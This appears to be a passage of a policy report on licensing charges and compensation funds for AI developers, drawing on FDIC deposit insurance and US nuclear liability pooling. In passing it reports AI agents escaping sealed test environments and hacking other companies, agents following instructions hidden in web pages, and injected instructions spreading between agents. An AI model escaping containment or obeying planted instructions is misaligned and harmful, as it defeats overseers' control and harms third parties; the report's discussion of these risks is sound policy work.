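A regulator that knew how expected loss rises with capability would still have to decide what the charge is for. If the expected loss is b·c², where c is capability and b is $1 million a year, a model with a capability of 10 has an expected loss of $100 million a year. At that level, a small increase in capability raises the expected loss at a rate of 2bc, or $20 million a year per unit of capability.

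To make the developer weigh this harm, the regulator could charge a uniform price of $20 million per unit. But the developer would then pay 2bc × c = 2bc², or $200 million, which is twice the expected loss. A price of $10 million per unit would collect the right total, but the developer would pay only about half the harm added by one more unit.

The uniform price collects too much when each unit adds more danger than the one before, because it charges the early units as much as the latest one. If losses grow as c^k, it collects k times the expected loss. With k = ½, each unit adds less danger than the one before, so the price collects only half the expected loss and the fund runs short.

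For a single developer, the solution is to charge the expected loss itself:

T(c) = b·c².

At a capability of 10 the developer pays $100 million, and going to 11 adds $21 million, which equals the added loss. The fund also needs a margin above expected losses. Adding 25% to the whole schedule would make every step 25% too expensive, so a fixed annual fee would distort the developer's decisions less.

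### When several developers cause one loss

This solution fails if the loss depends on what several developers build. Suppose two developers each have a capability of 5, and the expected loss follows the square of their combined capability, perhaps because attackers use the models together. The expected loss is still $100 million, but each developer pays only $25 million under T(c), so the fund collects half of what it needs.

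The missing money comes from the interaction between the two:

b(c₁ + c₂)² = b·c₁² + b·c₂² + 2b·c₁c₂.

The last term, worth $50 million here, exists only because both developers are active. To face the full harm of its own decisions, each must pay all of it, so the fund collects it twice. Each developer pays $75 million, and the fund receives $150 million for a $100 million loss. No schedule for two developers can give both the right incentives and also make their charges add up to the loss at every pair of capabilities.

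The regulator could refund $25 million to each developer. But a refund that depended on what the developer built would change the incentives again, so the regulator would have to set the amount in advance. The refunds would then equal the charges collected only if the regulator had correctly predicted how capable both systems would be.

Marginal charges work even less well for all-or-nothing harms. Suppose criminals need two developers' models for an attack with an expected loss of $100 million. Removing either model would prevent the whole loss, so each developer would pay $100 million. But if the criminals could carry out the attack with either model alone, removing one would change nothing, and neither developer would pay anything.

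### The first developer to reach a level

A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal raised a related objection. A carbon tax can treat all motorists alike because a thousand of them do about a thousand times as much harm to the climate as one. But the first company to reach a new level of AI capability advances the frontier, and companies that reach the same level later add less danger.

For example, five developers might reach the same capability level, with the leader adding $80 million to the expected loss and each of the four followers adding $5 million. Charging each developer $20 million balances the fund, but the leader pays only a quarter of the expected loss it adds, while each follower pays four times what it adds.

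The commenter suggested setting the levy relative to the best existing model. For example, it could apply only to models with at least 30% as many parameters as the best one, in proportion to how far they exceeded that threshold. If the best model had 100 billion parameters, the levy on a new model with 50 billion would be based on 20 billion. Once somebody had trained a model with 200 billion, the threshold would be 60 billion, and there would be no levy on another 50-billion-parameter model.

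The objection seems right for the danger the commenter had in mind, that a race at the frontier ends in catastrophe, but it is less convincing for accidents and misuse. More systems in use cause more accidents. A follower with poor safeguards may also add more danger than a careful leader did, especially if it publishes its model for anyone to download.

It could also be hard to establish who was first. In November 2026 two developers reached roughly the same record score within about a week of each other, and a company with an unreleased model might have reached it before either of them. In the example, $75 million would depend on the order.

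A charge in two parts would probably work better. Every developer would pay for the ordinary losses its system is likely to cause, and a developer that advances the frontier would also pay a surcharge for the increase in capability. The surcharge would have to apply to unreleased models too, or it would encourage developers to hide their progress. A new tax on training would not cover the models that today's leaders have already built, because, as Sammet and Wale concede, companies cannot be taxed in hindsight. A yearly charge for running a model would cover them.

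### Discounts for care

A charge based only on capability rewards a developer for building a less capable model, but not for taking more care with a given model. Trout found the same fault in US nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on reactor power.

A discount on the charge gives developers the right incentive to adopt a safeguard if it equals the reduction in expected loss. If a safeguard halves an expected loss of $100 million, the right discount is $50 million. With a discount of only $10 million, a developer will turn down a $20 million safeguard that would have reduced victims' expected losses by $50 million.

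But large discounts make mistakes expensive. If a fifth of the developers that receive the $50 million discount have a safeguard that does nothing, the fund loses an average of $10 million on every discount it grants. Somebody therefore has to verify that developers are taking care. Faivre and Cen warn that credits can invite gaming, and give the example of credits for paying authors whose work trains AI. A credit based on the total amount paid encourages a few large deals, while one based on the number of authors paid encourages many small payments. Similarly, a discount for safety spending would reward big budgets, whether or not the money made anything safer.

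The best candidates for reward are safeguards that outsiders can test by attacking them. An assessor can hire people to try to get past a model's refusals or steal its weights, and can repeat the test without warning. Good judgement is much harder to reward. A manager who postpones a release because something looks odd may have prevented a disaster, but no test will show it.

### Revenue multiplied by misalignment

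Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, left capability out of the tax formula altogether. They proposed

T = R × M,

where R is the revenue from an AI system and M, between 0 and 1, measures its misalignment. To calculate M, somebody would compare the system's likely effects with the futures people say they want, as recorded in a continuous worldwide survey. A system with revenue of $10 billion would owe $500 million if M were 0.05 and the full $10 billion if M were 1. Because the tax applies to revenue, a company with a profit margin of 10% would lose money once M exceeded 0.1.

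The formula uses revenue as a proxy for how much a system affects the world, so it has the weaknesses of any charge based on revenue. A system that earned $1 million could never owe more than that, whatever harm it did. The formula also works only if M is proportional to harm per dollar of revenue, so that a system that scores 0.2 does twice as much harm per dollar as one that scores 0.1. Nobody has shown that any measure of alignment works like this. Konya and colleagues take no firm position on how to combine people's conflicting wishes into one standard, although M depends on that choice.

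They acknowledge some of the limits. They suggest that the tax might rise faster than M. They exclude superintelligence because a misaligned one might do unlimited harm and they don't know what form an infinite tax should take. They also measure harm against a perfectly aligned system, so a system that does much more good than harm would still have to pay.

Their other idea does depend on capability. A developer would need a licence to release a powerful system, and more powerful systems would have to meet higher standards of alignment. This is less demanding than the tax because alignment has to be measured accurately only near the required standard. But Konya and colleagues worry that large companies could use the rules to their advantage, since start-ups with powerful models would face the same requirements.

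### How US deposit insurance priced risk

US deposit insurance is the main real example of a compulsory charge that rises with risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, protects customers' deposits when a bank fails, using a fund that banks pay into. For nearly 60 years every bank paid the same rate, initially about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, however risky it was. After many banks failed in the 1980s, Congress ordered the FDIC to charge riskier banks more, and the new rates began in 1993.

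The FDIC sorted banks into nine groups by their capital, which is the owners' stake that absorbs losses first, and by the ratings that government examiners gave them. Examiners knew things that published accounts did not show, and the capital measure gave a weak bank a clear target and a quick reward for reaching it. The healthiest group paid 23 cents a year per $100 of deposits and the weakest paid 31 cents, so a bank with $1 billion in deposits paid between $2.3 million and $3.1 million a year.

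This range was far too narrow for the risks. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports that 0.77% of banks in the healthiest group failed within five years, compared with 28.84% in the weakest. Banks in the weakest group were 37 times as likely to fail but paid only 35% more. If the healthiest banks had still paid 23 basis points and premiums had risen in proportion to failure rates, the weakest would have owed about 8.6% of their deposits every year.

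A bill of that size could easily have caused the failures the fund insured against, which is one reason the FDIC kept the range narrow. The fund also needed money quickly, and most banks were in the healthiest group. The risk of bankrupting the payer may be lower for AI, because the highest charges would fall on developers of the most capable systems, which can usually raise more money than a failing bank.

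Most banks then stopped paying. A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks while the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. For almost ten years, more than 95% of banks paid nothing, according to Garnett and colleagues. *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the financial crisis, gives a more cautious figure of at least 90% at any given time. By 2005, more than 1,100 new banks, with $262 billion in deposits, had never paid a premium. The fund's ratio to insured deposits fell from 1.33% at the end of 1996 to 1.21% at the end of 2006.

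Congress ended the restriction in 2006, and the FDIC replaced the nine groups with four categories. The table compares the premium rates for 2007 and 2008 with the banks' failure rates. The failure rates cover banks that were in each category at any time from 2007 to 2012, so some of them paid premium rates from after 2008.

| Risk category | Rate in basis points | Share that failed within five years |
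|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | 5 to 7 for the whole category | 0.51% |
| I, riskiest quarter | 5 to 7 for the whole category | 4.57% |
| II | 10 | 4.82% |
| III | 28 | 13.09% |
| IV | 43 | 60.60% |

The FDIC had ranked the categories correctly, but its rates differed much less than the risks. Banks in category IV were 119 times as likely to fail as the safest quarter of category I and paid about nine times the rate. Failure rates don't show how much each failure cost, so the fair ratio between the charges could be higher or lower than 119. An AI regulator might likewise rank models correctly and still have little idea how much more to charge for the riskiest.

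The FDIC also had far better data than an AI regulator would have. But so few banks had failed in the years before 2006 that its staff designed their model for small, healthy banks to predict ratings downgrades instead of failures. An AI regulator could similarly predict serious incidents instead of disasters, if it were willing to assume that incidents are a good guide to disasters. The FDIC's staff left the money that banks set aside for bad loans out of the model, because charging for it would have encouraged banks to set aside less. A charge based on the incidents that developers report would likewise encourage them to report fewer.

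The new rates came too late to build up the fund. The 2006 law also gave older banks about $4.7 billion in credits against their premiums, and the ratio was only 1.22% at the end of 2007. Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks failed. The fund's balance fell from $52.8 billion in March 2008 to minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, and it stayed negative for seven quarters.

The fund still had cash when its balance was negative, because the FDIC had subtracted $44 billion for failures it expected. But the cash was running out quickly. The FDIC raised every bank's rate by 7 basis points at the start of 2009, which at least doubled the bill for the healthiest banks in the middle of a recession. It then collected a special charge of $5.5 billion and made banks pay more than three years of premiums in advance, which brought in $45.7 billion. It could have borrowed from the Treasury but chose not to,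 partly to keep the fund directly financed by the industry.

In 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act raised the minimum ratio to 1.35% and removed the upper limit on the fund. It also changed the charge base from domestic deposits to total assets minus tangible equity, which includes money that banks borrow in other ways. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets held about 20% of the industry's assets but had been paying about 30% of the premiums. Under the new base their share of premiums fell to about 20%, while total premiums stayed roughly the same.

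The FDIC then examined losses since 1950. It found that moderate, steady rates would have kept the fund positive through both banking crises only if its ratio had exceeded 2% before each one. A 2% ratio in March 2008 would have meant a balance of about $89 billion, enough to absorb the $74 billion drop that followed. The FDIC made 2% its long-term target and used data from the crisis to improve its pricing formulas.

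The fund held $145.3 billion in June 2025, or 1.36% of insured deposits, according to Reg Report's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). A year later the FDIC proposed lowering its basic rates by two basis points for small banks and one for large banks, as ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. Established community banks were then paying basic rates of 5 to 32 basis points, according to the Kansas City Fed. The cut may be reasonable, but the FDIC proposed it once the ratio had passed the legal minimum, without waiting for the ratio to reach 2%. An AI fund would probably face stronger pressure to cut its charges in quiet years, because the disaster it was saving for might never have happened before.

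Deposit insurance also gives discounts for things the insurer can verify. Since 2009, banks that have issued long-term unsecured debt have been able to lower their insurance rates by up to 5 basis points, because the holders of that debt lose their money before the fund does. The FDIC can check this debt in a bank's accounts. An AI fund could give a similar discount to a developer with private insurance that pays out before the fund does.

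The 2026 proposal would also give large banks a discount of up to one basis point for preparing for their own failure. They would have to show that they could give the FDIC quick access to their data and internal systems (Bloomberg Government, *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*, 2026). Half a basis point would come from passing a test of a virtual data room, a secure online store of the bank's documents (Orrick, 2026). That half basis point would be worth $5 million a year to a bank with a charge base of $100 billion. The preparation makes a failure cheaper to deal with, even if it does not prevent one. An AI developer could earn a similar discount by showing, in a timed and unannounced test, that it can shut down every copy of a model on its own servers, though this would not help with a stolen copy.

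## What the fund could pay and when it would run out

The rate schedule determines how much money the fund takes in, but how long that money lasts depends on what the fund must pay for, which Karnow left mostly open.

### Which losses count

Karnow described losses ranging from direct to remote: corrupted data, a collision between two aircraft, a neighbourhood brownout, and a fall in the share price of a company that makes radar parts. If the Registry covered only immediate damage, it would pay for the collision but probably not the brownout, and certainly not the fall in the share price.

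Leaving out share prices seems right, because shareholders chose to take that risk. Other indirect losses are harder to dismiss. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $14 billion for lives lost and $42 billion for property. Most of the rest was output lost because people were afraid. A fund that paid only for the direct damage, meaning lives and property, would have covered about 37% of the total.

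The fund also needs a rule on what victims must prove. Karnow asked only for proof of cause in fact. The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, comes close to this after a severe release of radiation. Victims then have to show their injury or damage, what it cost, and a causal link to the radioactive material, but not that anybody was at fault (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021).

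The causal link may be the hardest part to establish for AI. Instruments can detect radioactive material, but the evidence of why an agent acted may be gone, for example if it followed instructions hidden in a web page that somebody has since changed. A licence could require operators to record what an agent read, what it wrote and which tools it used. Even with good records, Karnow's test covers far more losses today than it did in 1996. If a company uses AI to write its software, answer its customers and plan its deliveries, many of its ordinary business losses would not have happened in quite the same way without AI.

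The fund could cap what it pays per agent or per event. If it pays up to $1 million per agent and 50,000 copies of an agent fail together, it owes up to $50 billion. A cap of $20 billion per event protects the fund, but if losses total $50 billion, victims get only 40 cents for each dollar they lost. The fund also has to define an event. If a flaw hits 5,000 companies over three weeks and the fund counts each company as a separate event, the $20 billion cap applies to each company and in practice doesn't limit the total.

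*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which "AI incidents" qualify for cover. For the largest losses, Trout suggests a definition based on the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was harmed (such as critical infrastructure). The amount of damage is the easiest criterion to apply, although it may not be known until months after the event.

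Karnow did not expect the Registry to end lawsuits. A hotel could sue the Registry for refusing to pay, and a programmer could sue it for refusing a certificate. The victim of an agent designed to do damage could still sue the person who wrote it. Karnow did not say whether a victim who received 40 cents on the dollar could sue the developer for the remaining 60.

Trout would let victims of a catastrophe sue only the developer, without having to prove fault, and would cap what the developer owes. The cap should be well above what the company could pay, so that victims lose little from it. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. That seems plausible, but a cap fixed in dollars would protect a company that later became worth more than the cap.

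### A fund that looks sound

In this invented example, licensees together pay $1 billion into a fund at the start of each year. The fund covers one kind of disaster, which would cost $20 billion and has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is 0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million a year, so the fund collects 2.5 times that amount.

Without interest, however, the fund does not hold $20 billion until the start of year 20. The chance that the disaster happens in the first 19 years is

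1 − 0.98¹⁹ = 32%.

If the money earned 4% a year, the fund would be full at the start of year 15, and the chance of a disaster before then would be 25%.

Now let the yearly chance double every two years, because developers keep releasing more capable systems while the charge stays the same.

| Year | Chance in that year | Expected loss in that year | Fund if nothing has happened | Chance that the disaster has happened by the end of the year |
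|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | $0.8 billion | $4 billion | 11% |
| 6 | 8% | $1.6 billion | $6 billion | 25% |
| 8 | 16% | $3.2 billion | $8 billion | 47% |
| 10 | 32% | $6.4 billion | $10 billion | 76% |

By year six the expected loss is larger than the yearly charge, and the fund holds less than a third of what it would need.

If the charge rose with the risk, staying at two and a half times the expected loss, licensees would pay $1 billion a year at first, $4 billion a year by year six and $8 billion in year seven. The fund would be full at the start of year seven instead of year 20. There would still be a 25% chance that the disaster came before the fund was full, because a rising charge would not help in the early years, when the fund is nearly empty.

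The fund could borrow, as the US deposit insurer was allowed to do when its fund went into deficit. If the disaster happened in year ten of the original example, the fund would be $10 billion short. Repaying a loan of that size at 4% interest would take the whole $1 billion annual charge for about 13 years, leaving nothing for a second disaster in the meantime.

The fund could also sell catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the money in advance, receive a high rate of interest, and lose some or all of what they put in if the disaster happens. This would provide the $20 billion from the first day. But if investors wanted 6% a year for taking the risk, the bonds would cost $1.2 billion a year, more than the fund's income. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

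### Why more licensees may not help

Insurers normally reduce uncertainty by adding customers. In the table's example, each licensee has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss in any year. The table shows how much money per licensee the fund needs to have at least a 99.5% chance of paying all the year's claims.

| Licensees | If losses are independent | If one shared flaw causes all of them |
|---|---|---|
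| 20 | $100 million each | $1 billion each |
| 100 | $40 million each | $1 billion each |
| 1,000 | $19 million each | $1 billion each |

The expected loss is $10 million per licensee in every case. If the licensees share a flaw, they all have a loss or none do, so each new licensee raises the worst-case loss by the full amount the fund would have to hold to cover that licensee alone.

Real losses would fall somewhere between these two columns. If σ is the standard deviation of one licensee's loss (a measure of how widely it varies) and ρ is the correlation between any two licensees' losses, the standard deviation of the average loss among n licensees is

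σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n].

If licensees' losses are uncorrelated, going from 100 licensees to 1,000 reduces the standard deviation of the average loss per licensee from 10% of σ to about 3%, where σ is the standard deviation of a single licensee's losses. With a correlation of only 0.1, it falls from 33% to 32%, so the fund gains almost nothing from adding licensees beyond the first hundred.

Many AI licensees could suffer losses at once because they rely on the same suppliers. A few companies supply most of the models, and Trout and colleagues point to three cloud providers that supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking used by AI agents. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on Agentforce, a Salesforce product, and have shown that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another. Losses can also rise together when a court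 expands liability, because the ruling raises the cost of claims against everyone. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

Most application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, and developers replace much of their software every few months, which gives a flaw less time to do damage. None of the attacks that could work on every model has yet caused a major loss. But a backup helps more with an outage than with a leak, because switching models does not recover leaked data.

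### How US nuclear operators share the cost

US nuclear operators can cover large losses without first building up a fund. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combined $60 million of private insurance, the most insurers would offer, with a government guarantee of another $500 million. The Act limited an operator's liability to the total.

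The amounts have grown since then. The table uses figures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | All operators, up to about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion from 95 reactors |
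| Surcharge | All operators, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

A retrospective premium is a contribution that members of a pool owe only after a loss has occurred. The operators therefore have about $16.3 billion of cover from the first day without having to save it. In exchange, each has to pay towards accidents at the others' plants, which gives it a strong reason to care how well those plants are run.

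No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years. The limit exists because a larger annual bill could ruin some operators. Arceneaux and colleagues examined operators' accounts and concluded that they could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year.

The government layer guarantees less money than it appears to. The federal guarantee shrank as the industry's own cover grew, and it effectively ended for large reactors in November 1982, when the government licensed the eightieth. Congress has committed to deciding whether victims need more money, but the Act does not say where it would come from.

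The fee for the federal guarantee is probably the closest US law has come to Karnow's idea of charging more for a more powerful machine. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees*, a guarantee of $400 million to $500 million costs $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of the reactor's thermal capacity, the rate at which it is allowed to produce heat. A reactor with a capacity of 3 million kilowatts would owe $90,000 a year.

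Private insurers charge about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor, which is about 12 times the government's fee. But private insurers pay from the first dollar of a claim, while the government's guarantee applied only after their money had run out, which has never happened. The difference in price therefore does not prove that the fee was too low. Trout and colleagues note that the government has made a modest profit from the scheme.

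Insurers had paid about $522 million in claims and expenses by the end of 2018, for 243 alleged incidents since 1957. About $71 million of that was for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Insurers advanced money for living expenses and asked families to return what they didn't spend, and they returned several thousand dollars. The last lawsuit over the accident ended in 2003. This is good evidence that the first layer works, but no operator has had to pay a retrospective premium for damage to the public.

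Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because the operators do not pay for the worst accidents they might cause. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the most extreme accidents in operators' own risk studies would cost between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion outside the plant. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost more than $200 billion in total. An accident costing $56.8 billion would exceed the industry's cover by $40.5 billion, and victims or taxpayers would pay the difference.

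The subsidy would be worth about $4 million a year for each reactor if the chance of such an accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and about $40,000 a year if it were 1 in a million.

Supporters reply that victims are assured of money and probably get it faster than through ordinary lawsuits. The industry also says it would not build reactors without the limit. Arceneaux and colleagues add that the Act has met its aims at "a negligible cost to the public". All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the critics, because a guarantee costs the public nothing until somebody needs it. The critics seem right that there is a subsidy, though it could well be small.

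### Where AI differs

The nuclear scheme can divide a large loss into small shares because it has 95 reactors. If five frontier developers had to provide the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion.

An accident at one reactor also leaves most other operators able to pay, although some might have to shut down for inspection. After an AI disaster, customers and investors could abandon every developer at once, especially if the cause was a flaw that all their models shared. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a stock market crash and make credit harder to get. Developers would then owe retrospective premiums when they were least able to raise the money.

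Trout explains that American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells private nuclear cover, has no competitors, so its members can spread a large loss over many years of future premiums. An AI fund could not count on its present licensees still being in business in 20 years, and it would have to cover a technology that changes every few months. Even nuclear insurers have accurately priced only the losses below their own limit of $500 million.

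A nuclear accident usually does most of its damage near the reactor, but an AI system can harm people in many countries within hours. International law provides little extra money even for nuclear accidents. A convention on compensation would add at most about $57 million for an accident in the United States. An American AI fund would need rules on whether to pay foreign victims and how to treat harm from foreign models whose developers had never paid into it.

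Under the nuclear rules, reactors below 100 megawatts of electric capacity do not pay retrospective premiums. NuScale Power has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. With all six, the plant would produce 462 megawatts, but its operator would owe nothing towards an accident elsewhere. A developer that built six AI models just below a licensing threshold and ran them as a team would get the same exemption.

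### What developers could pay

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year.

The yearly charge in the invented example looks affordable for a company of Anthropic's size. If five developers shared the $1 billion equally, each would pay $50 million a quarter. That is 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, and it would have increased the company's operating loss to $617 million. If Anthropic had paid the whole charge alone, it would have paid about 1.5% of its revenue.

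The table covers the cost of the disaster itself. It divides three losses equally among five developers and shows how long a company with Anthropic's revenue would take to bring in its share if it spent nothing on anything else.

| Loss | Share of each developer | Time to bring in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $4 billion | 3 weeks |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | 15 weeks |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | Nearly 3 years |

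Revenue overstates what a developer could pay, because some of it has to go to staff and suppliers. A company with an operating loss has no profit to give up, so it would have to use its cash reserves or raise the money from lenders or shareholders. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its filing, so the fund might have to compete with many other creditors. Smaller licensees could pay far less, so equal shares would ruin them first.

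A $20 billion loss therefore seems manageable for five companies of this size, as long as investors still trust them afterwards. They might manage a $100 billion loss if they could pay over several years, as nuclear operators would. Only governments could pay for a $1 trillion loss.

Trout and colleagues argue that the government already carries this risk, because it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster. If so, it would do better to promise a backstop in advance and ask for something in return, such as contributions, security measures and access to information. But a backstop that costs developers little could make them less careful. The US backstop for terrorism insurance charges nothing in advance, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has had this effect.

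### Harms that no fund can repair

Even a fund that never ran out could not undo some harms. Money can support the family of someone who has died, but it cannot replace the person. It cannot make private medical records secret again after an agent has published them, or make people forget how to build a weapon once an AI system has explained it to them.

Other losses are so large that compensation would mostly move money from some victims to others, since nearly everyone who could pay would also have suffered losses. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion for the United States alone, about a third of what the country produces in a year.

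In the extreme case of human extinction, Trout points out that governments are judgment-proof too, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. A charge could still discourage developers from taking the risk, but it would have to be very large. If each life is worth $10 million, close to the value US agencies use, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of this each year would justify a charge of $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's yearly revenue. No developer could pay that for long, so the charge would work as a ban, which a legislature could pass directly if it wanted one.

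### Spending on prevention

A fund that cannot pay for the worst disasters can still pay for research to make them less likely. In the original invented example, spending $100 million a year on research would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1.5%, since that would save an average of 0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million a year.

The spending would also delay the date the fund is full from the start of year 20 to the start of year 23. If the research works, the chance of a disaster before the fund is full falls from 32% to 28%. If it achieves nothing, the chance rises to 36%. Spending on prevention can therefore leave victims better protected even though the fund fills more slowly, but only if the research works.

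Developers have an interest in such research because it could lower their charges. But safety research is a public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they have paid. Each developer would like the others to pay, and together they spend too little. Some fields are small. Trout and colleagues, for example, doubt that more than 50 people in the world work full-time on failures among groups of interacting AI agents.

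Trout would spend some of the fee revenue on projects that developers choose, using a method called quadratic funding. Each developer gives as much as it likes to any project, and the fund tops up the total to

project funding = (Σ√contribution)².

The total is calculated by taking the square root of each contribution, adding the square roots and squaring the sum. If four developers give $1 million each, every square root is 1,000. The sum is 4,000, and its square is $16 million, so the fund adds $12 million to the developers' $4 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the square root is 2,000 and its square is $4 million, so the fund adds nothing.

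The method gives more to projects that several developers want because each developer would otherwise wait for the others to pay. When four developers have each given $1 million, one more dollar from any of them raises the project's funding by about $4. A developer will keep giving as long as another dollar of research is worth at least 25 cents to it. If all four value the research equally, they stop when another dollar is worth 25 cents to each of them, or one dollar to the group. This is the right point to stop because further research would cost more than it was worth to them.

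The same result holds when developers value the research differently. Let Vᵢ′ be the value to developer i of one more dollar of funding, cᵢ the developer's contribution, and S the sum of the square roots of all contributions. An extra dollar from developer i raises the project's funding by S ÷ √cᵢ, so the developer stops giving when Vᵢ′ × S ÷ √cᵢ = 1, or Vᵢ′ = √cᵢ ÷ S. These values add up to 1 across all developers, because the square roots add up to S. This assumes developers ignore the cost of the top-up, though the money comes from charges they have paid.

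The formula is easy to cheat. A developer that passes off its $4 million as four gifts of $1 million from different companies gets $16 million for its project instead of $4 million. With 16 gifts of $250,000, it would get $64 million. A licensing authority should be able to catch this, because it knows who the licensees are.

Trading favours is harder to spot because the gifts look like honest support for good research. Two developers that each put $2 million into their own project get no top-up. But if each gives $1 million to its own project and $1 million to the other's, each project receives $4 million.

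The top-up can also become very large. If four developers gave $50 million each to one project, the formula would set the project's total funding at $800 million, and the fund would have to add $600 million, more than half its yearly income in the example. The fund would need a limit on top-ups, and once the limit applied, developers would no longer have the right incentive to give.

A more basic weakness is that only developers choose which research to support. They would have good reason to support research that makes their models safer and their charges lower, but much less reason to support a study that might show that a profitable product is too dangerous to sell, or better preparations for a pandemic, which would help the public whichever company was to blame. Trout would steer their choices through the risks listed in the yearly survey that sets the fee. That would help with listed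 risks that a developer can reduce, but the fund should probably keep part of its research budget for independent scientists to allocate.

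## Collecting the charge and enforcing the licence

The fund can spend only what the licensing authority collects. The amount depends on when the charge falls due, who owes it, and what happens to a developer that doesn't pay. Under Karnow's scheme, the developer pays before release, and airlines and hotels turn away any agent without a certificate. A government has more ways to collect a charge, but each has gaps.

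### When the charge falls due

| Due | What the authority knows by then | What the charge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing power | How capable the model turns out to be and how widely people use it |
| At release | Test results | Models that the developer keeps for its own use |
| Every year | Test results, use and incidents so far | Models whose developer has closed down |
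| Per use | How much people use the model | Copies that run on private or stolen hardware |

The gap in the second row is serious because models can do harm before anyone sells them. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that by September 2026 AI agents had several times broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. A charge due at release would have collected nothing towards the damage if the developer had not yet released the model. It would also give developers a reason to keep their best models in-house.

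A charge due before training covers those models, but the authority has to base it on computing power, which is a poor measure of danger. The authority could get round this by billing an estimate first and correcting it later. New York's Department of Financial Services does this under state law with the companies it supervises. They normally pay their estimated annual bill in four equal instalments and settle the difference once the department knows its actual costs (Counsel Stack, *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*). An AI developer might pay $40 million before training. If tests of the finished model then put the charge at $60 million, the developer would owe another $20 million, and if they put it at $25 million, it would get $15 million back.

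A charge per use tracks the cost of everyday accidents well but gives little protection against rare disasters. If people send a model a trillion requests a year and the expected loss from disasters is $100 million, the charge is a hundredth of a cent per request. Somebody who needs only fifty requests to plan an attack pays half a cent, which won't deter them. The charge can still fill the fund, because harmless users pay it too.

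A deposit before training, followed by a yearly charge for as long as anyone at the company runs the model, would probably leave the fewest gaps. The yearly charge should be based on the number of days the model is in use. Otherwise a developer could avoid it by starting a model just after one billing date and retiring it just before the next.

### Developers, deployers and cloud companies

The developer is the obvious payer, because there are few frontier developers and they decide how capable a model becomes and what safeguards it has. The companies that deploy a model could pay separately for the permissions they give it, but collecting from thousands of deployers would cost more than collecting from developers. A separate charge on deployers makes sense mainly for dangerous permissions, such as control of a power grid. The authority would then have to subtract what deployers pay from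 the developer's charge, or the fund would collect twice for the same risk.

Cloud companies could collect the charge for the government, much as employers withhold income tax. These companies know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but not what the resulting model can do. A developer that owns its data centres would have to report on itself.

Cloud companies may be more useful as gatekeepers. The law could forbid them to rent out enough computing power for a frontier training run unless the customer holds a licence. This is Karnow's method with data centres in place of airlines, and nobody would have to find the developer afterwards. A developer could still rent smaller amounts from several providers unless the providers compared records.

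### New York's bill to developers

No law in force in December 2026 seems to charge AI developers according to the risk or capability of their models. The closest law is New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

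The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Act also covers developers that have started but not finished training a frontier model, so internal models fall within the law.

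The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The Department of Financial Services sets the shares to cover the cost of administering the Act. The share is a licence charge, because a developer must pay it to operate, but it only recovers the regulator's costs, and none of the money compensates victims.

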